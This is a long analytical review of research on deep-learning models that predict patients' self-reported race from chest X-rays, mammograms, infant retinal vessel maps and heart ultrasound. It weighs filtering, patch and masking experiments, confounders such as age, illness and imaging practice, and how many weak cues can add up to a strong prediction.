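| AUC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

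Reducing images from 512 to 160 pixels per side discards 90% of the pixels and lowers AUC by two points. The team's published summary emphasises that race remains predictable above chance from an image of 16 pixels, but the AUC at that size is 0.63, which is a weak signal. Sixteen pixels can still show the image's overall brightness and roughly how much of it the body fills, and build, age, illness or exposure could affect both. In the Michigan cohort, age alone predicted race about as well, with no image.

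Together, the resizing and filtering results show that separate frequency ranges of the image each contain the signal. An image 80 pixels wide cannot represent a wave that repeats more than 40 times across it, and the band-pass ring from 100 to 150 contains only waves that repeat between 50 and 75 times. These two versions of the same X-ray have no frequencies in common, yet networks trained on them reached 0.92 and 0.84. Neither a single fine-scale artefact, such as a grid pattern at one spacing, nor a purely coarse feature, such as the outline of the heart, could produce both results.

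### Cutting the image into nine

Frequency filters test whether the signal depends on the scale of the detail, but not where in the image the signal is. To test location, the team divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid of equal patches. In one set of runs, they set a single patch to zero and retrained a network on the rest. In the other, they kept a single patch, enlarged it to full size and retrained a network on it.

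Removing a patch made almost no difference. Whichever of the nine they removed, the AUC for White patients against all others was 0.90 or 0.91. The results for a single patch varied much more:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that in most cases one ninth of the image gave a performance "almost identical" to that of the whole. The table supports this only loosely, and only for the top row. With the whole image, the network has an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranks 9% of pairs of patients wrongly. This rises to 13% in the top row (AUC 0.87) and to 18% or 19% in the middle row, about twice the whole-image figure. The bottom centre patch, at 40%, is close to useless. It would be fairer to say that the upper third of the X-ray is nearly enough on its own, the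 middle third contains much of the signal, and the bottom third contains much less.

The experiment was partly meant to rule out markers, the small letters or labels that staff place on an image, often in a top corner. If markers revealed race, perhaps because different clinics used different ones, the corner patch should predict race best, and removing it should lower the AUC. The top centre patch did slightly better than either corner, and removing a corner left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. This is good evidence that markers are not the main source of the signal.

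The weak bottom row has at least two possible explanations. Most of the area below the diaphragm appears as dense, pale tissue with little contrast, which would make differences between patients hard to see. Or the features that reveal race could be concentrated higher up, in the shoulders, collarbones and upper ribs. The team's chest CT results support the first explanation. A CT scan consists of slices that don't overlap, and the network predicted race about equally well from slices at the top, middle and bottom of the chest. The lower chest therefore seems to contain the information, and an X-ray may show it badly. The comparison is indirect, because the CT patients were different people from another collection.

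A patch covering one ninth of a 224-by-224 image has about 5,600 pixels, slightly fewer than the 6,400 in an 80-by-80 image. The whole chest shrunk to 80 by 80 gave an AUC of 0.92 for White patients, while the best single patch gave 0.88. The two experiments used different network designs, so the gap may not be exact, but a coarse view of the whole chest seems to be at least as informative as a detailed view of one part.

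### Testing a fixed network on damaged images

For noise, blur and lung masking, the team altered only the test images. The network had learned from intact X-rays, so these experiments measure what that network relied on. These are the AUCs in the preprint's supplementary tables:

| Test images | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| With random noise | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
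| Blurred | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Lungs removed | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Lungs only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The table's figures for noise and blur don't match the main text of either version, which gives 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. The text's range for blur is the same as the table's range for noise, so someone may have mislabelled a row or replaced one set of results. The network's accuracy fell substantially by either set of figures.

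Both kinds of damage were severe. The noise had a variance of 0.1, which typically changes each pixel by about 0.3, or nearly a third of the full range if pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Gichoya and colleagues conclude that no reasonable amount of noise removes the ability to detect race. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their other claims, because they tested a network that had not been trained on noisy images. A network trained on such images might do better, so the figures above may understate how much information the noisy images contain.

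Blurring, like shrinking, removes fine detail. The fixed network dropped to between 0.59 and 0.72 on blurred images, while a network trained on images shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels reached 0.84. The strength of the blur affects the comparison, but much of the gap is probably because the fixed network relied on fine detail that a retrained network can do without. The low-pass and resizing results show that race can be predicted without fine texture, although the blur result alone might suggest otherwise.

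The team separated the lungs from the rest of each image with a segmentation program, which marks the pixels that belong to an organ, and checked its output by hand. They tested the network on about 2,700 images in which they had blanked out either the lungs or everything else. Without the lungs, the network still got about 85% to 87% of pairs right. With only the lungs, it got about 68% to 74% right.

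The score without lungs shows that much of what the network relied on lies outside the lungs, in the bones, heart, soft tissue or background, or in the outline left by the missing lungs. The lower score for lungs alone is harder to interpret, because lungs on a black background look very unlike a normal X-ray, and the network may have failed partly for that reason.

*Mask of truth* (2024) found the same asymmetry in networks trained to diagnose disease from whole chest X-rays. For every condition, they did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, although a doctor would look for pneumonia in the lungs. The networks' AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered nearly the whole image. A better score without the lungs is therefore not specific to predicting race, and could reflect how networks respond to masked X-rays in general.

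The same work shows that masking can locate a signal confined to one part of the image. In one set of fundus photographs, networks trained and tested on images without the optic disc performed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.58 when the mask removed the disc and 0.44 when it removed a box around it. No mask, patch or filter has produced as clear a result for race in chest X-rays without destroying the image.

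Sutariya and Petersen trained new networks to detect disease from whole X-rays, images masked to the lungs plus a margin, or images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. Training on the altered images avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. They then used a probe to predict race from the networks' features. On test images from the training hospital, the probe's AUC for race was 0.64 for whole images, 0.63 for masked ones and 0.64 for cropped ones. On CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, it fell from 0.62 for whole images to 0.57 with masking and 0.59 with cropping.

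Those scores are far below 0.98 because the networks had learned to find disease, not race. The region around the lungs was evidently enough to account for the little information about race that the networks had picked up in Boston, while the part of the signal that carried over to Stanford depended more on the rest of the image. Masking also lowered the AUC for disease, the networks' main task, from 0.74 to 0.70 at Stanford, while cropping left it almost unchanged. Sutariya and Petersen also prefer cropping because a mask creates sharp artificial edges that a network can learn as a shortcut.

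### Race in maps of infants' retinal vessels

A colour photograph of the retina reveals race because the back of the eye contains pigment, and people with darker skin tend to have more of it. *Ocular Pigmentation Impact on Retinal Versus Choroidal Optical Coherence Tomography Imaging*, a study of 114 preterm infants, graded the pigmentation of each retina as blond, medium or dark. Of the 54 infants with African American mothers, 14 had dark retinas and 6 had blond ones. Of the 52 with White mothers, none had dark retinas and 35 had blond ones. From those counts, the grade alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.82.

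Coyner and colleagues tested whether removing pigment from an image also removes information about race. They used retinal photographs of premature babies being screened for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the growing retinal vessels that can cause blindness. Software for this disease often first converts the photograph into a vessel map, a grey image showing only arteries and veins, on the assumption that this removes the effects of pigment and lighting. If the assumption holds, a network should be unable to predict race from the map.

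The 2021 preprint by Coyner, Singh and colleagues, *Not Color Blind*, describes the experiment in detail. It used 4,095 photographs of 245 infants from seven American centres, 94 of them Black and 151 White according to their parents. The team excluded infants with abnormal vessels, earlier treatment, or a sibling in the study. A segmentation network called a U-Net gave each pixel a value from 0 to 255 for how likely it was to belong to a main vessel. The team then simplified the maps in three ways:

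- Thresholding set all pixels below a chosen value to zero, which removed the uncertain ones.
- Binarising made every remaining pixel pure white, which removed differences in brightness.
- Skeletonising thinned every vessel to a line one pixel wide, which removed differences in width.

For each version they trained a new network, 40 in all, and tested it on 70 infants whose images it had not seen. These are retraining experiments, so they show what information the maps contain. Infants had about 19 test photographs each, and combining the predictions for one infant gave a second, higher score. Some of the resulting AUCs were:

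| Version of the image | AUC per photograph | AUC per infant |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Grey vessel map | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Binarised map | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Skeletonised map | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| Skeletonised, only pixels valued 200 or more | 0.795 | 0.943 |
| Binarised, only pixels valued 10 or less | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| Completely black image | 0.504 | 0.500 |

Removing colour, brightness and width barely affected the prediction. A second researcher in the group repeated part of the work with a different split of the infants and a different training procedure, and got a per-photograph AUC of 0.98 from colour photographs and 0.97 from vessel maps. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a simple error, such as the same infant appearing in both the training and test sets.

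Coyner and colleagues offer two explanations. Black and White infants may have different retinal vessels, or the U-Net may trace vessels differently in darker eyes. They favour the second, because 93% of the infants in the U-Net's training data were White. It may trace faint vessels poorly against a dark background, or confuse retinal vessels with those of the choroid, the layer of vessels underneath. The maps of White infants contained more vessel pixels.

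The row for pixels valued 10 or less strongly supports this explanation. The U-Net considered these pixels at most 4% likely to be part of a vessel, and the grey images made from them look completely black. Once binarised, these images gave an AUC of 0.970, almost the same as the full binarised map. Most of the information was therefore in faint debris around the vessels, where differences in pigment or lighting could leave a trace. Binarising raised the AUC of the full map because it turned this debris white, which made it easier for the network to use.

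The team itself objects that it had trained the U-Net on grey images with adjusted contrast, so the U-Net had never processed colour. That objection seems weak, because vessels in a grey photograph still stand out more or less clearly depending on how dark the tissue behind them is, and adjusting contrast does not make all eyes look alike.

The debris cannot explain everything. The AUC per photograph was still about 0.80 when only pixels valued 200 or more were kept, which left the vessels the U-Net was at least 78% sure of, and those vessels were thinned to lines to remove their width. Either the pattern of the vessels differs between the groups or the U-Net misses more of their branches in darker eyes.

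Among adults, average vessel width differs between racial groups. *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning* reports a summary measure of vein width that averaged 158 pixels in Black participants and 149 in White ones, with a standard deviation of about 16 in each group. If the widths follow a bell curve, that measure alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of about 0.66. Software measured these widths from photographs, so pigment may have affected them. Coyner and colleagues cite a study in Sydney that attributed the apparently wider vessels of East Asian children to contrast at the vessel's edge. Width also can't explain the results on the skeletonised maps, because the team had removed it from them.

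Training a U-Net on equal numbers of Black and White infants, then repeating the experiment with its maps, would directly test whether the original maps recorded pigment. A sharp fall in AUC would mean that they did. Until someone runs this test, the experiment shows only that the vessel maps contain information about race, which may not come from the vessels themselves.

The test set had 27 Black and 43 White infants, so small differences between the rows mean little. The team also describe comparing the two groups on birth weight and age, but not on which of the seven centres took the picture. All the centres used the same type of camera, but the centre could still contribute to the signal if the centres served different mixes of families and differed in lighting or technique.

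### Differences that affect the whole image

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that race information is spread across the whole X-ray and all its frequencies and will be difficult to isolate. The experiments support that conclusion. But information this widespread need not come from the body, because exposure and processing also affect every pixel.

If a hospital's software raises the contrast of every image by 10%, by multiplying each pixel by 1.1, the row of four pixels 5, 3, 5, 3 becomes 5.5, 3.3, 5.5, 3.3. Its average rises from 4 to 4.4, and the wave around that average grows from 1 to 1.1. In a full image, too, multiplying the pixels by a constant multiplies every Fourier coefficient by that constant. The 10% difference therefore remains in whatever coefficients a low-pass, high-pass, band-pass or notch filter keeps, and in any patch cut from the image. If X-rays from one group of patients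 were processed this way more often, a network could use the difference to recognise that group in every one of these experiments.

A high-pass filter completely removes a uniform shift in brightness, because adding 2 to every pixel changes the average but not the waves. The high-pass results are therefore evidence against overall brightness as the sole cue, but not against contrast, sharpness or graininess. Graininess, which increases when fewer X-rays reach the detector, is an especially plausible cue at the finest frequencies. Random noise is about equally strong at every frequency, whereas anatomical structure gets much weaker as the waves get finer, so the finest frequencies may reflect the exposure more than the patient.

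*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trained networks to tell which of several large collections an ordinary photograph came from. A network trained only on high frequencies was right 79.2% of the time, and one trained only on low frequencies 70.4%, both close to the accuracy with unfiltered photographs. The collections differ in what people photographed as well as in how the images were processed, so the networks may have used either clue. Networks can also detect race in X-rays after similar filtering, but that alone does not establish that the signal is anatomical, since the collection a photograph came from is also detectable after filtering and is not part of the body.

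One known difference of this kind is the direction of the X-ray beam, which alters the whole picture. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) compared beam direction by race in about 141,000 chest X-rays. The beam passed from back to front in 31% of the images from Black patients and 24% of those from White patients. A network that recognised only beam direction would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.54. Beam direction alone is far too weak to explain an AUC of 0.98, though several such differences could add up.

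The patient's body can also cause differences across the whole image. A thicker chest absorbs and scatters more of the beam, which lowers contrast throughout the image, and staff or automatic controls may raise the exposure to compensate. Body build would then affect every patch and every frequency, partly through anatomy and partly through the exposure setting. Cutting up or filtering the image cannot separate these two effects, but researchers can compare patients of similar build, age and health.

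## Analyses that control for differences between patients

Researchers can use patients' records alongside their images to estimate how much of a model's ability to identify race comes from average differences in age, weight and illness between racial groups.

### Three ways to control for a confounder

If researchers suspect that a network infers race from body weight, they can test this by predicting race from weight alone. If weight gives an AUC of 0.55 and the network reaches 0.95, recorded weight cannot explain the network's accuracy. But records are usually cruder than images. Body mass index (BMI) is a single number, weight divided by the square of height, while an X-ray also shows where a person's fat and muscle lie. A network could therefore learn more about race from a patient's build than BMI can provide.

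Researchers can instead sort patients into groups of similar weight, called strata, and test the network within each one. If it still predicts race there, it must be using something besides weight, unless weights still vary widely within the stratum. For example, the standard "normal" BMI range of 18.5 to 25 includes people 1.75 metres tall who weigh anything from 57 to 77 kg. Each stratum also contains fewer patients than the whole collection, which makes the results less certain.

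In matching, or balancing, researchers select training images so that weight, for example, has the same distribution in every racial group. Weight then no longer helps to predict race, so training does not reward the network for relying on it. However, selection discards images, which can lower accuracy by itself, and matching the groups on one characteristic can make them differ more on another.

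All of these methods control only for characteristics that someone recorded.

### Predicting race from patients' records

Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from several characteristics without using images. Using BMI in CheXpert, the Stanford collection, they got an AUC of 0.55, with 25,000 patients for training and 7,515 for testing, 8% of them Black. Because staff might record BMI more often for one group than another, they also predicted race from whether a patient had a BMI on file, which gave an AUC of 0.52. Jabbour and colleagues got similarly weak results in the Michigan cohort, with AUCs of 0.52 for BMI and 0.55 for sex.

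For mammograms, the most obvious difference between patients that could explain the race predictions is breast density, the proportion of glandular tissue to fat. Density, recorded in four classes in the Emory data, predicted race with an AUC of 0.54 on its own and 0.61 when combined with age, compared with 0.81 for the network that used the mammograms.

To test how much disease contributes, the team predicted race from the 14 labels attached to each chest X-ray, which software extracts from the radiologist's report. The labels cover conditions such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and include "no finding" and "support devices" (such as tubes and wires). The best AUC for Black patients was 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 in CheXpert, and the results for White and Asian patients were lower. These figures could understate what disease contributes, because the labels record only whether a condition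 is present, while a network may also detect how severe it is.

Finally, the team combined age, sex, disease and body build to predict race for patients at Emory. Three kinds of statistical model reached AUCs of 0.64 or 0.65, while the image networks exceeded 0.95.

According to the abstract of the journal article, race detection "is not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates". According to the discussion, however, these and other features together could be partly responsible. The evidence supports only this more careful claim, because many weak cues can add up to a strong one.

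### How weak cues add up

If a cue is a measurement that follows a bell curve with the same spread in each of two groups, and the group averages differ by *d* standard deviations, its AUC is Φ(*d*/√2). Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. An AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.36, a difference few people would notice.

Suppose there are 55 such cues and they are independent within each group, so knowing one of a patient's cues doesn't help predict the others. Adding the cues gives each patient a total score.

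1. The differences between the group averages add up to 55 × 0.358, or 19.7.
2. The standard deviation of the total grows only to √55, or 7.4, because independent variations partly cancel.
3. The groups' totals therefore differ by 19.7/7.4, or 2.66 standard deviations.
4. The AUC of the total is Φ(2.66/√2), or 0.97.

A researcher who tested each of these cues separately would get 0.60 for each and might dismiss them all, even though together they would match the accuracy of the chest X-ray networks.

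The result depends heavily on independence. The table compares independent cues with cues that have a correlation of 0.1 with each other within each group, which is weak by the standards of medical data:

| Number of cues, each with an AUC of 0.60 | Combined AUC, independent | Combined AUC, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
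| 55 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

With that correlation, no number of cues would raise the combined AUC above 0.79. Real patient characteristics are usually correlated. For example, heavier patients have more heart disease, and older patients have more of most diseases. Reaching 0.97 from cues this weak would take dozens that are almost uncorrelated with one another.

The calculation proves that weak results for single confounders do not rule out a joint effect. It does not show that such a set of cues exists or what the cues would be. They could as easily be 55 small differences in anatomy as 55 traces of illness or equipment.

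In the combined test at Emory, age, sex, disease and build together predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65. Reaching 0.95 would take about 18 independent sets of cues that informative. If the signal is a sum of weak cues, most of them must be missing from the records or recorded only crudely.

### Comparing similar patients

In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues list AUCs for predicting race within groups of MIMIC-CXR patients of similar weight or age, or of the same sex. In the whole collection, the same type of network had an AUC of 0.93 for Asian patients and 0.94 for Black and White patients.

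| Group | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Normal weight | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Overweight | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Obese | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Aged under 20 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Aged 20 to 40 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aged over 80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
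| Women | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Accuracy stays high in every group, which shows that networks do not need differences in weight, age or sex to predict race. This is much stronger evidence than the weak AUCs for BMI or age alone. Some figures come from very few people, such as the 8 underweight Asian patients in the test data, so small differences between rows mean little.

In the training data, 58% of images from Black patients and 43% of images from White patients showed women. A network that recognised sex perfectly and nothing else would separate Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.57. Networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.92 among men and 0.95 among women, so they must detect much more than sex.

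The team also used the age groups to test whether the signal came from hardship that accumulates over a lifetime, in which case race should be easier to predict in older patients. For Black patients, the AUC rose from 0.91 at ages 20 to 40 to 0.95 at ages 60 to 80, which the team treats as no appreciable difference. The older group also had nearly five times as many training images, which could account for the rise. The result is evidence against a signal that builds steadily with age, but not against effects of early-life circumstances, which would be present at every age.

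The same approach gave a similar result for breast density. The mammogram networks' AUCs within the four density classes were 0.81, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.76. The lowest was for the densest class, which was also the smallest.

To control for disease, the team trained and tested a network only on X-rays labelled "no finding" (35,307 for training and 18,362 for testing). The journal version lists AUCs of 0.91 for Asian, 0.95 for Black and 0.94 for White patients, compared with 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93 for the whole collection. The preprint swaps these two sets of figures, so one version must be wrong. The conclusion is the same either way, because no AUC differs by more than 0.03 between the two sets.

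Visible disease is therefore not necessary for predicting race. But "no finding" means only that the radiologist's report mentioned none of the listed conditions. These patients may still have high blood pressure, kidney disease or early changes in the heart that the radiologist did not think worth reporting.

### An unexplained fall to 0.75

One result, an AUC of 0.75 in MIMIC-CXR, does not fit the others. The journal article's table of experiments lists it for a network's predictions "after training on dataset with equal disease distribution". The article's text does not discuss it, and the preprint has no such experiment.

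The team's other results make it hard to believe that balancing disease between racial groups removes most of the signal, though the figure suggests this at face value. If disease labels, which predict race with an AUC of 0.61, were one independent cue within the total AUC of 0.94, removing them would lower the total only to about 0.937. The networks also predicted race just as well among patients with no finding.

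The fall could also come from a smaller training set. To give every group the same mix of diseases, the team probably had to discard many images, and MIMIC-CXR includes fewer than 2,000 Asian patients. But the networks for separate weight groups also trained on small sets, and the one for underweight patients still scored 0.97 for Black patients with only 820 training examples. Lost data could explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it.

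The remaining images may also have been unusual, because a sample with equal numbers for each disease contains more patients with rare and serious conditions than the hospital's normal mix. If serious disease, or the tubes and wires that come with it, obscures the features a network uses, as may have happened in the Michigan cohort, the network would score lower on such a sample.

The line may also describe a different kind of network. Every other figure in the table measures race prediction, but the description omits what this network was trained to predict. In the preprint, a probe for race on a network trained to detect disease scored 0.86 for Black patients, so an AUC of 0.75 would be less surprising for a diagnostic network.

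The team could narrow this down by training a second network on the same number of randomly chosen images and testing both networks on the same patients. If both scored about 0.75, the cause would be the size of the training set. If only the balanced network did, the team would need to look more closely at the disease mix or the selection of patients. Until then, the 0.75 is a reason for some caution about the claim that disease plays no part.

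### Removing bone from the image

Bone density is higher on average in Black than in White Americans, and dense bone looks bright in an X-ray. The team did not have bone density measurements for these patients, so they altered the images. They capped pixel brightness at 60% of the maximum, which turns the brightest areas a flat grey, and trained new networks on the altered images. These networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 in CheXpert, about the same as on intact images.

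They concluded that race information is not confined to the brightest pixels, but this does not rule out a contribution from bone. Suppose that air-filled lung has a brightness of 0.2, a rib crossing it 0.4 and the spine 0.8. Clipping lowers the spine to 0.6 but leaves the rib unchanged, so the difference in brightness between rib and lung still depends on the rib's density. Clipping also keeps the shape and size of every bone, because the edges of the flattened areas remain visible.

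Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that they had no way to check how much bone remained in the clipped images. They suggest that future work separate the signals before reconstructing the image.

The team also found that the average pixel brightness of different tissues did not predict race (AUC 0.50). This weakens the idea that one group's tissue looks brighter overall, but an average discards the pattern within each tissue, which a network would mostly use.

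### Deliberately varying the mix in heart ultrasound

Balancing a confounder tests whether a model can still make its prediction without it. Researchers can also strengthen the confounder and measure how much the prediction changes. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, using echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the beating heart). They had 433,469 videos from 30,762 patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 videos, one per patient, from Stanford.

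They first trained networks on the Stanford videos without any balancing and tested them at both hospitals:

| Prediction | Stanford | Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Age (average error, years) | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Black or not (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Asian or not (AUC) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| White or not (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Networks predicted race far less accurately from heart ultrasound than from chest X-rays. Networks trained on single views at Cedars-Sinai had even lower AUCs for race, between 0.54 and 0.63, although combining four views raised the best to 0.72. Small training sets do not explain this, because the same networks predicted sex and age well.

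The team then built sets of patients, choosing how strongly race and sex were linked in each. At a bias of 0.5, half the White and half the non-White patients were men. At 0.8, men made up 80% of the White patients and 20% of the non-White patients. At 1.0, all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women. They did the same with age, splitting patients at 65, and then reversed the experiment, predicting sex or age while varying the racial mix.

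Across these experiments the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At full bias it matched the networks' accuracy for sex or age. This makes sense because the two labels had become identical, so a network trained to separate White men from non-White women can succeed by recognising men. The AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age, whatever the racial mix. Race was so hard to detect in these videos that linking it to sex or age gave the networks almost no extra information.

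The experiment shows that a confounder can produce a prediction of race nearly on its own. In ordinary data, its effect depends on the size of the imbalance. A network that detects sex with an AUC of 0.84 would reach about 0.70 for race at a bias of 0.8. At Cedars-Sinai, however, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. With that gap, the same network would reach only about 0.51 for race. Matching the groups on sex lowered the AUC for White patients from 0.59 to 0.57, so sex accounted for only a small part of this already weak signal.

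Illness probably mattered more. Using only patients' recorded diagnoses, Duffy and colleagues separated White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as their single-view networks did with the videos. Chronic kidney disease, for example, appeared in 41% of the records for Black patients and 25% of those for White patients, and hypertension in 71% and 60%. Both conditions can change the heart in ways visible on ultrasound. Signs of illness could therefore account for the networks' performance, though the similar AUCs don't prove that the networks used them.

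This is a good explanation for heart ultrasound, but not for chest X-rays. Predictions from records of illness and build had an AUC between 0.61 and 0.65 in both settings. The networks did little better than that on ultrasound but far better on X-rays. Duffy and colleagues say that they cannot extend their findings to other kinds of image. The two hospitals used mainly the same make and model of ultrasound machine, which may have helped the predictions of sex and age carry over from one hospital to the other.

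### Health insurance from normal X-rays

Some of the most important differences between patients, such as income, housing and work, rarely appear in hospital records. American records include insurance, which is a rough guide to income. Networks can predict a patient's insurance from chest X-rays, but Jabbour and colleagues found that age alone predicted it equally well, largely because Americans become eligible for Medicare, a public programme, at 65.

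Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, tried to rule out this explanation. They kept only frontal X-rays of patients under 65 with no finding and no support devices, which left 41,571 images from MIMIC-CXR and 10,220 from CheXpert. They trained three types of network to separate public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare) from private insurance. The best AUCs were 0.67 in MIMIC-CXR (0.70 in the version published in 2026) and 0.68 in CheXpert.

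The team controlled for demographic differences in two of the ways already described. Predicting insurance from age, race and sex, without images, gave an AUC of at most 0.59. When the team trained and tested only on White patients, the best network again had an AUC of 0.67, so the prediction is possible without differences between racial groups. The AUC of one of the other two networks fell from 0.64 to 0.60, which the team suspects was due to a problem with its training settings.

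The preprint's conclusion that common demographic factors do not mediate the prediction goes too far. Demographics alone gave a weak AUC of 0.59, but the network's AUC was only 0.67. If age, race and sex were independent of the network's other cues, they would supply a little over a quarter of its power to separate the groups. The team also recorded age in only three bands (under 40, 40 to 49, and 50 to 64), while a network can estimate age more finely from the image.

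Health may explain some of the rest. People under 65 qualify for Medicare mainly through long-term disability or kidney failure, so the public group includes seriously ill patients even when their lungs look normal. If a patient had changed insurance over the years, Chen and colleagues used the type that implied the lowest income, so a label may not match the patient's insurance on the day of the X-ray.

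They repeated for insurance the patch experiment that Gichoya's team had used for race. The AUC was between 0.63 and 0.66 with any one of nine patches removed, and between 0.61 and 0.65 with only one patch kept. The upper two thirds of the chest were more informative than the bottom third. The signal for insurance is therefore spread out much like the signal for race. They suggest that networks may be detecting traces of clinical environments, equipment or routes through care, but they did not test this, and their images mixed front-to-back and back-to-front views.

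*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared how well 117 models performed for patients with different insurance. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group, but 28% in the Medicaid group and 32% in the private group. The AUC differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 models when patients were compared within hospitals, but in none when they were compared within both hospitals and age bands.

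That does not quite show that age explains the whole gap between insurance groups. For the false positive rate, the share of patients without a condition whom a model wrongly flags, the typical gap fell only from 0.089 to 0.063 when patients were compared within age bands. The gap expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054, because each band contained fewer patients. A gap of 0.063 is compatible with no real difference, but also with a modest one that the groups were too small to reveal.

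### When the confounder is part of what the label records

Age is a straightforward confounder. If the Black patients in a dataset are younger because of who attends the hospital, controlling for age removes the distortion this causes.

Illness and income are different, because they can result from how a society treats people of a given race. Suppose that being Black in the United States makes a person less likely to get good early care for high blood pressure, that untreated high blood pressure enlarges the heart, and that the enlarged heart shows on an X-ray. High blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause (race) to an effect (the image). Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would remove this part of race's effect and make the image look less related to race than it is.

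If race is a social construct, as Gichoya and colleagues define it, such differences do not contaminate the label. Duffy and colleagues similarly argue that health differences between racial categories partly reflect structural racism, and that presenting the predictions without that context risks suggesting that races are distinct biological types.

Whether to adjust therefore depends on the question. A biologist studying whether ancestry affects chest anatomy would want to compare people who have lived in similar conditions. A hospital worried that a diagnostic model treats Black patients differently has less reason to adjust, since a model that infers race from signs of untreated illness can still do harm.

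Adjusting for differences between patients can also remove a real biological signal. Gichoya and colleagues list body build, breast density and bone density among their possible confounders, but a biological explanation would point to these same traits. If controlling for them had removed the signal, the result would have identified a physical basis for the prediction, but not its cause, which could be ancestry, diet or work.

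A signal that remains after every adjustment is not necessarily biological. The AUC of 0.95 among patients with no finding could reflect inherited anatomy, but also childhood nutrition or physical labour, which no one recorded. To separate these explanations, researchers would need data on patients' genetic ancestry and living conditions as well as their self-reported race, so that they could compare people of similar ancestry who have lived in different circumstances.

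## Studies of how the image was taken and processed

Staff might X-ray one group of patients differently from another, and a network could recognise race from the difference. Banerjee and colleagues list scanner settings, equipment models and technicians' habits or biases as possible explanations for their results, but argue that these are not enough on their own. Their networks also worked at hospitals whose images were not used in training, where local habits should differ. They add that in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, staff imaged patients of all races in the same places and by the same processes. In the journal version, Gichoya and colleagues say only that the processes were "presumably" independent of race.

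The caution is justified, because hospitals take images in more than one way. If racial groups differ in health, even a rule that applies to everyone, such as using the portable machine for anyone who cannot stand, produces a different mix of images for each group.

### What transfer between hospitals rules out

Transfer to other hospitals is better evidence, but only against some acquisition factors. A network can use a trace of the equipment at a second hospital only if the trace looks the same there and is linked to race in the same direction. A quirk of one hospital's contrast software would probably meet neither condition, but a practice common to American hospitals could meet both. For example, emergency X-rays may look different from routine ones, and Black patients may more often arrive through the emergency department in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. If so, a network that learned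 the look of an emergency X-ray in Boston could use it to predict race in Atlanta.

The hospitals in these tests are also fairly similar. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of work published between 2015 and 2019, which found that the data used for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states contributed none. MIMIC-CXR comes from Massachusetts and CheXpert from California.

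A single imaging practice would have to differ enormously between groups to explain the results. Suppose that a share *p* of one group's X-rays and a share *q* of another's show some trace of how they were taken, such as a back-to-front beam. A network that detects only this trace, and detects it perfectly, has an AUC of 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2. For the network to reach 0.98, the trace would have to appear in, for example, 98% of one group's images and 2% of the other's. No plausible hospital practice divides patients so sharply, so an explanation based only on acquisition needs many traces combined.

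### One machine, one site and photographed X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on chest X-rays and mammograms from a single type of equipment, and on images from a single hospital location. They report that race prediction remained robust, and give the figures in a supplement. A network cannot use differences between types of machine if every image comes from the same type. But one machine can take quite different pictures depending on the voltage, the distance to the patient and the patient's posture, and a single site may treat both emergency and routine patients.

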